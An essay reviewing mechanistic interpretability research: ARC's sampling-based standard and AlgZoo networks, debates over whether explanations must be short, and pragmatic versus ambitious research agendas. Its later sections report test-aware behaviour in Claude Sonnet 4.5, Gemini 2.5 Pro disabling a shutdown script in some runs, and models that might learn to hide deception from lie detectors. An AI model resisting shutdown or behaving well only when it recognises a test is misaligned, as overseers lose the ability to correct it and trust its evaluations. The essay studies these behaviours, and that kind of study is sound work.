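ARC now concentrates on a standard that is easier to apply. An explanation meets it if it lets us estimate a network's average output at least as accurately as we could by running the network on random inputs with the same amount of computation (*Competing with sampling*, 2025).

The estimate has to be mechanistic, meaning that we deduce it from the network's structure. ARC has no formal definition of the term, but one of its examples makes the idea fairly clear. Suppose a network takes 20 bits as input, and a crude argument from its structure suggests that its average output is 0. We run it on 100 inputs and get 1 every time. Sampling would give an average close to 1. A mechanistic estimate would be 100/2^20, or about 0.0001, because nothing we know about the structure connects those 100 inputs with the million others. If the network does always output 1,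 we have to find out why before we can use that fact in the estimate.

The matching sampling principle is ARC's conjecture that a good enough explanation always exists. In a simplified form, it holds that for any network design there is a procedure that takes the weights, an explanation and a tolerance ε, and gives a mechanistic estimate G with

(G − true average)² ≤ ε² × variance of the output

in roughly the time it takes to run the network 1/ε² times. The right side is the squared error to expect from that many random tests. The explanation can't be longer than some fixed multiple of the network's own size. It could still cheat by simply stating the true average, so the full version requires good estimates across many randomly chosen questions about the network.

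ARC wants to match sampling in every case because it expects the same methods to do much better on networks with a lot of structure. It is especially interested in failures too rare to show up in tests. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. We would need around 10^18 random tests to estimate the catastrophe's probability directly. If we knew the three conditions and knew they were independent, we could estimate each condition's probability separately, with about three million tests in total, and multiply the results.

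These explanations don't have to make sense to people. ARC expects networks to contain structures too complex for anyone to understand fully, so an explanation could be as long and as unreadable as the network, provided an algorithm can use it.

Finding such an explanation after training might be impossible in the worst case. Most cryptographers believe that someone could scramble a program so thoroughly that no practical analysis of its code would reveal more than its inputs and outputs. According to *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, ARC plans to avoid this problem by watching training and recording structure as it forms.

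### Networks with 10 and 32 weights

In January 2026, ARC released a collection of trained networks, each with 8 to 1,408 weights, as test cases. ARC's *AlgZoo* describes three of them in detail, all recurrent networks trained to give the position of the second largest number in a list.

The smallest of the three has two neurons and ten weights and reads two numbers, so it has to find the smaller one. ARC also built a perfect version by hand, which is easier to follow. After this version reads both numbers, its first neuron holds the second number minus the first, and its other neuron holds the first minus the second, with zero replacing any negative result. For the list 3, 5, the neurons hold 2 and 0, and the network chooses the first position. For 5, 3, they hold 0 and 2, and it chooses the second.

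The trained network is slightly less precise and gets about one list in 13,000 wrong. It computes a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, where x₀ and x₁ are the two numbers and the positive coefficients a₀ and a₁ depend on which of six regions the numbers fall in. ARC's explanation checks the regions one by one:

- The signs of the ten weights, and whether each of four weights is larger than 1 in size, cost 14 bits.
- In four regions, it is enough to know which coefficient is larger, which costs 4 bits.
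- In the other two, the coefficients must be almost equal. They match to within one part in 2^11, a coincidence that costs 11 bits in each region, or 22 altogether.

The total is 40 bits. Almost no surprise remains, because the calculation gives the error rate nearly exactly. The calculation takes only a few operations, while measuring such a low error rate by sampling would take tens of thousands of tests.

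By ARC's criterion, we fully understand a network when the total surprise is no greater than the number of bits of optimisation that selected it. For example, if only one in 2^40 random settings of the weights would do as well, training applied about 40 bits of optimisation. This measure is closely related to the description length from singular learning theory. ARC didn't measure the optimisation in this network, but it argued that training probably had to make the coefficients in those two regions nearly equal, so 40 bits is plausible. The only firm upper limit is the size of the weights, which is 320 bits if each weight takes 32 bits.

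The criterion excludes this region-by-region method for larger networks, because the number of regions grows exponentially with the length of the input list. Even if each input number only tripled the total, a list of ten would produce 59,049 regions. At one bit per region, the explanation would be over four times as long as 432 weights at 32 bits each.

ARC's next network has 32 weights, takes three numbers as input and is right 98.5% of the time. ARC used approximate symmetries to avoid checking every region separately. Its estimate of the network's accuracy is about as good as one from sampling with the same amount of computation. ARC thinks it more or less fully understands the network, though it is less sure than it was with the first. ARC also used its analysis to build a version by hand that is right 99.99% of the time.

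### Where the method stops

The third network has 16 neurons and 432 weights, takes ten numbers as input, and is 95.3% accurate. ARC put substantial effort into understanding it and made real progress, but didn't understand it fully.

Two of its neurons keep track of the largest number so far. One holds the largest number before the latest, and the other holds the amount by which the latest number exceeded it. After the list 3, 8, they hold 3 and 5. If the next number is 5, the first neuron becomes 3 + 5 = 8 and the second becomes 0, because 5 doesn't exceed 8. (These values are approximate, and the first neuron never goes below zero.)

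Three more neurons build on these two. Two of them each leave out one recent number, find the largest of the rest, and subtract the latest number. The third does the same without leaving any out. This is useful because leaving out a number lowers the maximum only if that number is the largest, and then the maximum falls to the second largest. ARC extended the idea by hand-building a network with 22 neurons, which calculates the maximum with each of the ten numbers left out in turn. The network is right 99% of the time.

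ARC knows one good algorithm for the task and some of what the trained network does, but it doesn't count this as an explanation of the trained network. It can't calculate from this why the network is right 95.3% of the time rather than 90% or 99%. It hasn't worked out how the small errors in its descriptions of the first five neurons add up. The other 11 neurons have denser connections, and ARC couldn't match most of the trained neurons to neurons in its own network.

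ARC first set the easier goal of matching sampling. This is still hard because sampling is very efficient for a network this small. Running the network once takes about 2,900 multiplications, so 10,000 runs take about 29 million. With that many runs, sampling typically gets within about 0.2 percentage points of the true accuracy. A mechanistic method has to do as well on average over many versions of the network with noise added to the weights, so one lucky estimate isn't enough.

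Two readers described partial solutions in the comments on *AlgZoo*. One closely matched the activations of four neurons (R² of 0.992) with a simple formula that uses the two largest numbers so far and the time since the largest appeared. This reader had not yet examined most of the other neurons or worked out how the network tracks the position of the second-largest number.

The other reader, Keane, found that replacing every number except the two largest with zero made the network 100% accurate. This suggests that interference from the smaller numbers causes its mistakes. Removing almost any neuron badly reduced the accuracy, so the network seems to use all of them. Keane also found that the set of active neurons follows a fairly stable sequence after the network receives a large number. Once we know that sequence, we can combine the steps into a single linear calculation. When another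 commenter asked for an estimate of the accuracy derived from the weights, Keane gave a more detailed analysis of these calculations but no estimate.

Nobody appears to have met the challenge as of October 2026. According to the ARC researcher's overview, the group doesn't yet fully understand any non-trivial problem that requires identifying structure in a network and using it to improve an estimate.

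ARC has done better with networks that haven't been trained. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that for wide multilayer perceptrons (MLPs, networks made of ordinary layers of neurons) with random weights, its method, which never runs the network, gives more accurate estimates than sampling. But AIcrowd, which is running a contest with ARC to improve these methods, says the methods break down as the networks get deeper, and describes the same problem for trained networks as "remarkably hard". ARC announced a prize pool of at least $100,000 for the later rounds, all of it for networks with random weights.

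### From 432 weights to billions

People can understand some networks with far more than 432 weights. Nanda and colleagues explained most of what a network with 226,000 weights does when it performs modular addition, and the transformers in the compact proofs have about 8,300 weights. The structure of the task and the standard of explanation matter at least as much as size. ARC acknowledges the earlier work on modular addition but thinks the field is still far from being able to fully understand the AlgZoo networks in ARC's sense.

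The trained network may be hard to explain partly because it is small. ARC's hand-built algorithm needs 22 neurons, while the trained network has only 16, which may force it to use neurons for several purposes and make more errors. A larger network might solve this task in a way that is easier to explain, much as Gao and colleagues got smaller circuits from wider sparse transformers, though it could also find a more complicated solution.

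ARC points out that large language models can easily do the AlgZoo tasks, and concludes that fully understanding these small networks is practically a prerequisite for fully understanding a language model. This is persuasive as a claim about methods, because if a method can't account for the accuracy of 16 neurons, we have little reason to expect it to account for the accuracy of billions of weights. It is less persuasive as a claim about this particular network, since a language model may find the second-largest number in a completely different way. Fairly few people have tried to explain the network's accuracy, and although they have failed so far, nobody has proved that a good mechanistic estimate is impossible.

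Partial explanations of large models can still be valid despite this failure. When Gurnee and colleagues changed Claude's internal count of characters, its decisions about line breaks changed too. That result holds whether or not anyone can calculate the model's overall loss. But the 432-weight network shows that we may learn little from such findings about the rest of a model's behavior. ARC had worked out what several neurons do and could even write a more accurate program for the task, but it couldn't derive the network's error rate. This hardly matters for ordinary inputs, because we can measure the error rate by testing. It matters for failures too rare to appear in tests, because we would have to estimate their rate from an explanation.

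## Must an explanation of a model be short?

ARC would accept an explanation that is as long as the network, because an algorithm would use it and nobody would have to read it. Most researchers in mechanistic interpretability want explanations that people can read. These have to leave out most of what is in a large model, and some critics doubt that anything short enough to understand could explain the model at all.

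### The incompressibility argument

Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, and Laura Hiscott make this objection in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). Their argument has three premises:

1. A model's distinct capabilities are in its weights, which take up terabytes in today's advanced models.
2. An explanation that people can grasp and work with has to be short, ideally short enough for short-term memory. That means about a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte.
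3. If a paragraph could capture the model's behaviour, engineers could probably make the model orders of magnitude more efficient, and nobody would have needed such a complex system in the first place.

They conclude that a short explanation of such a model is unlikely to exist. The argument also assumes that engineers can't shrink a model from a terabyte to a kilobyte, a factor of a billion. That seems safe, since quantization made Llama 3.1 8B only four times smaller with little harm on most tests.

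Hendrycks and Hiscott quote an earlier version of this argument from Geoffrey Hinton's 2018 interview about explainable AI. His example was a network that decides whether a picture contains a pedestrian. If any simple rules could settle that, he said, "it would have been a solved problem ages ago". This is good evidence that there are no simple rules of the kind programmers tend to think of, but weaker evidence against short rules in general, because a short rule can be very hard to find.

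Hendrycks and Hiscott add that a compressed account of a model leaves out the edge cases. A list of core features might describe the model's ordinary behaviour, but they argue that much of its complexity handles situations in which no simple rule gives the right answer. Risks also often arise in those situations. They quote Bob Rehder, a professor at New York University, who wrote that explaining something leads learners to search for general patterns and may make them overlook exceptions. Pruned networks similarly do worst on unusual images.

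### What the explanation has to do

Premise 3 is true of an explanation that reproduces everything a model does. Anyone who had one could turn it into a program, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the same function. For a model that has stored many unrelated facts, that program is long. For example, a model with a trillion parameters that stored 2 bits per parameter would contain 250 gigabytes of information. As plain text, that is about 42 billion words, which would take someone over 300 years to read without a break.

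An explanation of one decision can be far shorter. Gurnee and colleagues can explain in a sentence that Claude starts a new line before "aluminum" because the word is too long for the space left. Nobody could replace Claude with that sentence, so premise 3 doesn't apply to it.

A short answer to a question about a model may hold only if the rest of the model is as we think it is. The top comment on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a 2025 post by an OpenAI researcher, argues that to answer even one question perfectly, we would have to show that no hidden structure elsewhere in the model invalidates the answer. The commenter adds that this is hard in practice as well as in theory, partly because networks repair themselves. When researchers remove one part, other parts can take over its work, which hides what the removed part was doing.

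The line-break experiments, for example, show that Claude's internal character count matters, but they don't rule out that some unusual kind of text triggers another mechanism. We could investigate that text too, and the explanation might again fit in a sentence, but we would first have to know which text to examine, so that part of the objection about edge cases still stands.

### Long explanations made of short parts

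The second premise is the weakest. People understand many things that are longer than a paragraph by reading one part at a time. A phone book is easy to understand despite its length, because each line makes sense without the others. A chess position can be very hard to understand even though it takes only a few lines to write down, because the value of each piece depends on where the others are.

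How much the parts of an explanation interact therefore matters more than its length. Bushnaq and colleagues split the weights of a small language model into about 10,000 pieces. If each piece interacted with ten others, there would be about 50,000 interactions, which a team could catalogue. If every pair could interact, there would be about 50 million, and larger combinations would add many more.

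They found that few pieces mattered for a typical token, but that switching off a badly chosen combination of the others could change the output drastically. Goodfire's *Intentional design* claims that interpretability tools already let us divide models into distinct parts and attach meanings to them. This claim goes further than these results, and Goodfire is a company with a commercial interest in such tools.

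An explanation can also have a separate part for each range of inputs. A mathematician commenting on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* asks whether we might find explanations that each cover a small region of the data, instead of one explanation for all of it. ARC explained its ten-weight network in roughly this way, but the method needs too many regions for longer lists.

In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) describe two forms of explanatory optimism, the conjecture that Gauderis and colleagues relied on. The strong form is that people can understand everything important to an intelligent system's behaviour if they have enough time, concise explanations and tools such as memory aids. The weak form is that they can understand most of it.

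The length of an explanation would not by itself refute either form of the conjecture. The greater threat is what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call alien concepts, which a model needs for its computations but nobody can translate into human terms. They do not argue that such concepts are rare, and they leave later work to define which systems the conjecture covers.

### When the reader is another AI system

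Premise 2 fails if the reader is an AI system, which can consider far more than a paragraph at once. *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (Lillicrap and Kording, 2019) raises the possibility that people can never understand a complex trained network but that some future AI could. A more modest idea is to have an AI system read the long explanation and answer people's questions about it.

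*Rethinking Interpretability in the Era of Large Language Models* (Singh, Inala and colleagues, 2024) argues that language models can explain larger and more complex patterns to people than earlier methods could. It also warns that they can invent explanations and require immense computing power. In *Predictive Concept Decoders*, Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025) train assistants to interpret another model's activations. *Scalable end-to-end interpretability*, a forum post from the same month, proposes this as a general approach.

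The person who asks the question still gets a short answer, but now has to trust it without having read the reasons, and the assistant could be convincing but wrong. *Automated interp Research Agenda* (2026), from a group at Oxford, warns that the reasoning a model writes out is not a reliable account of what happens inside it, so asking the original model doesn't solve the problem either.

We can test an assistant's particular answers. If it attributes a line break to the character count, we can change the count and see whether the break disappears. An assistant could also run many more of these tests than a person could, though it would still have to find the edge cases.

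If an explanation could be meant for any reader, including a computer, every model's weights would count as its explanation, because a computer can reproduce everything the model does by running it. We therefore need some standard other than reproducing the behaviour, such as ARC's demand for a mechanistic estimate.

### Explaining how the network was made

Lillicrap and Kording accept that a trained network may have no short description. They recommend understanding it through its architecture, its objective (the quantity that training is meant to improve) and its learning rule. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, though the trained network has millions of weights.

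Lillicrap and Kording compare two games. There are 255,168 possible games of tic-tac-toe, but a player who follows three rules can never lose. For Go, nobody knows a short list of rules that plays well. The useful rules have a heavy tail, so after a player learns any small number of them, the rest still contain a lot of information about how to play better. People have long tried to condense Go into instructional books, but Lillicrap and Kording think these attempts have largely failed.

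They also cite the number of possible games, which they estimate at 10^1600 even when counting only reasonably likely ones. A fact that rules out half of them is nearly useless, since a thousand such facts would still leave about 10^1299. But a short rule can cover a large number of cases. There are about 10^301 strings of 1,000 bits, and one line of code computes the parity of any of them.

Perfect play in Go has low Kolmogorov complexity because a short program can specify it. The program follows every possible continuation to the end of the game, then chooses the move with the best guaranteed result. No computer could finish running it, however, and a set of rules that a player could apply in a reasonable time seems to need a long description.

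Recognising objects is different because it depends on information from the outside world. Lillicrap and Kording give the example of balloons, which adults know are made of rubber or foil, are often held by children and clowns, and appear in a famous song about red ones. These facts don't follow from any general principle, and people know about roughly 30,000 categories of object. As of 2019, researchers could not readily compress networks trained on ImageNet below about 100,000 parameters, and people couldn't understand the compressed networks either.

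Lillicrap and Kording draw the same conclusion about brains. Human DNA contains at most about 6 billion bits, and most of it probably has little to do with the brain. The rules by which a brain develops and learns may therefore be much easier to describe than what it has learned, so Lillicrap and Kording advise neuroscientists to concentrate on those rules.

Explaining a model by its training recipe is useful because we can change the recipe and predict the result. *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* (Lindsay, 2020) reviews several examples. Image networks tend to rely too much on texture and too little on shape. When researchers trained a network on pictures that kept the shapes but varied the textures, it relied less on texture, so the original training data explain at least part of this bias. Training on degraded pictures also made networks better at handling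 degraded pictures, but only those with the same type of degradation.

The recipe explains much less about one particular model. Suppose a company trains ten copies of a language model from different random starting weights, and one copy behaves differently when it recognises a test. All ten have the same architecture, objective and learning rule, so these can't explain the difference. If we add the training data and the starting weights, the description determines the trained weights exactly. But to learn anything from it we would have to repeat the training, which would give us the same unexplained weights.

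Lillicrap and Kording acknowledge part of this problem when they note that a listener could hear every training image and its label described and still not grasp them as a whole. They say a better account would be an intermediate language in which people could write a powerful network directly, without training it. ARC came close to this for one small task when it built a network by hand to find the second-largest number in a list. The hand-built network still didn't explain the trained network's accuracy, so being able to write a good program for a task is different from understanding a particular model that does it.

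### Understanding as compression

The argument for short explanations begins with a link between understanding and compression, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi draw from a 2019 paper by the philosopher Daniel Wilkenfeld. On this view, we understand a set of observations if we can compress them into a form that lets us reproduce them or predict new ones. For example, recording the position of an ideal pendulum 100 times a second for an hour would give us 360,000 numbers. An equation containing the size of the swing, its period and its starting point would reproduce them all.

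Ayonrinde and Jaburi define structure as compressibility in this sense. They argue that a network generalises to the extent that it learns the structure in its training data, so a network that generalises has internal structure that an explanation can expose.

This is compatible with the incompressibility argument, because one compares an explanation with a table of the model's answers and the other compares it with the model's weights. In the transformers that find the largest of four numbers, the 8,300 weights take about 133,000 bits at 16 bits each, while a table of the answers to all 16.8 million sequences would take about 100 million. The weights are already a compressed description of the behaviour. Structure in the behaviour guarantees a description shorter than the table, but not necessarily one shorter than the weights. A description shorter than the weights exists for finding the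 largest number, but may not exist for a model full of unrelated facts.

Brevity isn't enough, either. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) point out that a zip file is shorter than the original file, but it isn't obvious that we understand it any better. In *Evaluating Explanations*, they therefore treat simplicity as one of several "explanatory virtues", properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. Others include accounting for many observations together and predicting observations that weren't used to form the explanation. The circuit that predicted a sparse model's mistakes on long nested lists had this last virtue.

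The simplicity of an explanation can be measured by the number of things it assumes, its description length or its Kolmogorov complexity. These measures can rank explanations differently. An account of addition that refers to a single "arithmetic module" assumes fewer things than one that refers to five frequencies, but it may take many more bits to describe what the module does.

Another virtue, which they take from the physicist David Deutsch, is being hard to vary. Their version says that no small edit to a good explanation E should increase

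log P(data | E) − k(E)

where k(E) is the explanation's complexity. If we measure complexity by description length and use logarithms to base 2, this is MDL's two-part sum with the sign reversed. A hard-to-vary explanation is then one that no small edit can improve by the standard of MDL.

The formula also shows when an explanation should leave out an edge case. Suppose the explanation predicts the model's behaviour badly on an unusual input, losing 10 bits each time the input occurs, and describing the exception would take 40 bits. If the input occurs five times in the data, describing the exception saves 50 bits, so the explanation should include it. If the input occurs three times, the description saves only 30 bits and should be left out. The calculation includes how often the case occurs but not how much harm it could do, so Hendrycks and Hiscott are right to worry about short explanations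 in safety work.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer a partial answer by arguing that the right level of precision depends on the purpose. Someone who wants to make crude changes to a model can accept a rougher explanation than someone who must guarantee that a critical system is safe. Such a guarantee may require a much longer explanation that includes very rare exceptions.

### Higher-level descriptions

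Hendrycks and Hiscott still want to understand models, but at a higher level. They note that meteorologists don't predict the weather by following every molecule. They prefer representation engineering, which studies patterns of activity across many neurons. In a simple version, researchers record a model's activations on two prompts that differ in one respect, such as honesty, and subtract one set from the other. The result is a direction called a steering vector. If it has captured honesty, adding it to the model's activations should make the model more honest, and subtracting it should make the model less honest.

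They say they have used the approach to make models more honest, harder to attack and less knowledgeable about dangerous subjects. They also argue that individual components reveal less than their organisation does, because models often keep the same overall behaviour after losing entire layers. That doesn't quite follow. Several layers might do similar work, which could explain the result whether or not the model's organisation had a simple description.

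Lillicrap and Kording are sceptical that the brain can be described as compactly as a gas. Temperature and pressure describe a gas well because its atoms are interchangeable and have short memories, but each brain cell may be unique, with a memory that goes back to the animal's birth. Lillicrap and Kording accept that a rough description could predict something specific, such as eye movements. They argue, however, that no compact description could perform a task that depends on a complicated environment.

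Steering vectors don't have to perform the task, because the model still does that. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 post by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, describes how Anthropic used one to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour on existing tests had fallen to 0%, apparently because it had got much better at recognising them. When the researchers subtracted a vector for this awareness, made from a single pair of prompts, the rate rose to about 8%. They did this with a very incomplete understanding of how the model recognised tests.

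But the same post reports that several steering vectors completely stopped the model from mentioning that it was in a test without bringing out the bad behaviour. "Awareness of being tested" is therefore a convenient label for directions that have different effects. Researchers also have to check that a change in behaviour comes from removing the awareness, not from a side effect of disturbing the model.

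### When there may be no shortcut

So far, we have treated an explanation as something that lets us predict a model's behavior with less work than running the model. *The limited upside of interpretability*, a 2022 forum post, argues that this probably won't be possible for advanced AI. An astronomer can calculate the Earth's position millions of years from now without simulating every moment in between, but the only way to find out what a computationally irreducible system will do is to run it.

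Irreducibility is different from incompressibility, because even a simple rule can be hard to predict. For example, one rule halves a whole number if it is even, and otherwise triples it and adds one. Applying this rule repeatedly, starting from 27, takes 111 steps to reach 1. Nobody knows a general formula for the number of steps, so people find it by following the rule. If a model were like this, we could have a complete one-page explanation of it and still be unable to predict what it would do.

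The post argues that an AI agent and its environment resemble an ecosystem, which often can't be predicted this way. It cites the Human Brain Project, a $1.6 billion attempt to simulate the brain from the bottom up, as a warning to interpretability researchers. It acknowledges that coarse models, such as those from game theory, can make reliable predictions, but only about a limited range of questions.

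One reply to the post accepts that nobody can predict every action of an advanced system without running it, but argues that detailed knowledge of it can support coarse predictions. We can't say which moves AlphaZero will make, but if we know roughly how it works, we can predict that it will win. We might also find that a model checks whether it is still in a training environment, and that changing the result of this check changes its behaviour. The commenter calls this scenario unrealistically optimistic but says that irreducibility doesn't rule it out.

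The reply is persuasive, because irreducibility can apply to one question about a system and not to another. For example, Gross and colleagues proved that their small transformers were highly accurate, and the proof took far less work than running every sequence. The post's case also rests on an analogy with biology, not a proof about neural networks. But neither side has shown how often the questions that matter for safety can be answered by a shortcut.

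### Pragmatic and ambitious research

These disagreements affect what researchers choose to work on. Neel Nanda, who led the work on modular addition, now leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda in 2025, reports that Nanda considers the most ambitious vision of the field "probably dead". In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team says it has stopped trying to reverse-engineer models completely. Its reasons include self-repair and the errors that sparse autoencoders still make when they reconstruct activations.

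The team now measures progress with proxy tasks, such as finding a goal that other researchers have secretly trained into a model, and it tries the simplest methods first. In one test, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down, even when asked to allow the shutdown. The model's written reasoning suggested that it was confused about whether to finish its maths problems or allow the shutdown. When the researchers told it that shutdown took priority, it always complied. This explanation fits in one sentence, and the researchers could test it without examining the model's neurons.

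This approach needs only short explanations of particular behaviours, so it can succeed even if Hendrycks and Hiscott are right about whole models. The DeepMind team is less dismissive of ambitious work than they are. It calls such work "one bet among several" and asks that people judge it by whether it helps with real tasks.

Hendrycks and Hiscott say that the returns from interpretability have been "roughly nonexistent". They cite a DeepMind study of the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla, in which researchers spent months finding the parts involved in one task, but those parts did worse when the format changed slightly. They also cite a neuron in the language model BERT that seemed to respond to one kind of sentence until researchers tried another dataset. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* replies that interpretability has already improved AI systems. For example,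 the discovery of induction heads, which help transformers continue repeated patterns, led to better designs for another type of network. "Nonexistent" is too strong, but these improvements came from partial findings and don't show that anyone can explain a whole model.

*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* still argues for understanding networks fully. One reason is that outward behaviour may not distinguish between hypotheses, such as whether or not a model is scheming. Another is that future models will probably be very different, and a method is more likely to keep working if we know why it works.

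As evidence of progress, the post compares a circuit found in 2022 with circuits from OpenAI's sparse transformers. The older circuit has over two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, which is more than 1,500 channels in total. The newer ones explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about six channels and neurons. The author acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect, because OpenAI trained the newer models to be easy to interpret. Every existing method still scores zero on the strictest tests of explanations, and the author accepts that full understanding might be impossible.

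This research depends on being able to divide long explanations into parts that people can study separately. One possible next step is an interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model. If its parts interacted too much, researchers might understand many individual circuits but still be unable to explain the whole model.

The pragmatic approach can fail in a different way. The DeepMind team points out that a lie detector that only catches a model writing "I should lie now" could pass its proxy task and still miss strategic deception. A commenter on the ambitious post adds that using the detector's output to correct models gives them an incentive to hide what it detects, and suggests that deeper understanding might be harder to evade. A later post, *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, calls the pragmatic approach "quietly broken" while accepting its appeal.

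Commenters on the DeepMind post also disagree about how science makes progress. One doubts that Newton or Darwin could have said in advance how their theories would be useful, and worries that demanding a payoff within ten years discourages important discoveries. Another answers that the vast majority of progress comes from small improvements.

*Scalable end-to-end interpretability* sees merit and faults in both programmes. It says that pragmatic work pays too little attention to how networks build complicated computations from simpler ones, and that ambitious work is indirect and possibly hopeless. It proposes training AI assistants to handle the complexity, which would keep the focus on real behaviour.

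ARC is still searching for mechanistic explanations, which its returning executive director describes in *Returning to ARC* as an ambitious bet that directly addresses the core difficulties of alignment. This programme doesn't need short explanations, so the incompressibility argument doesn't count against it. But nobody appears to have found an explanation of the 432-weight network, of any length, that meets ARC's standard.
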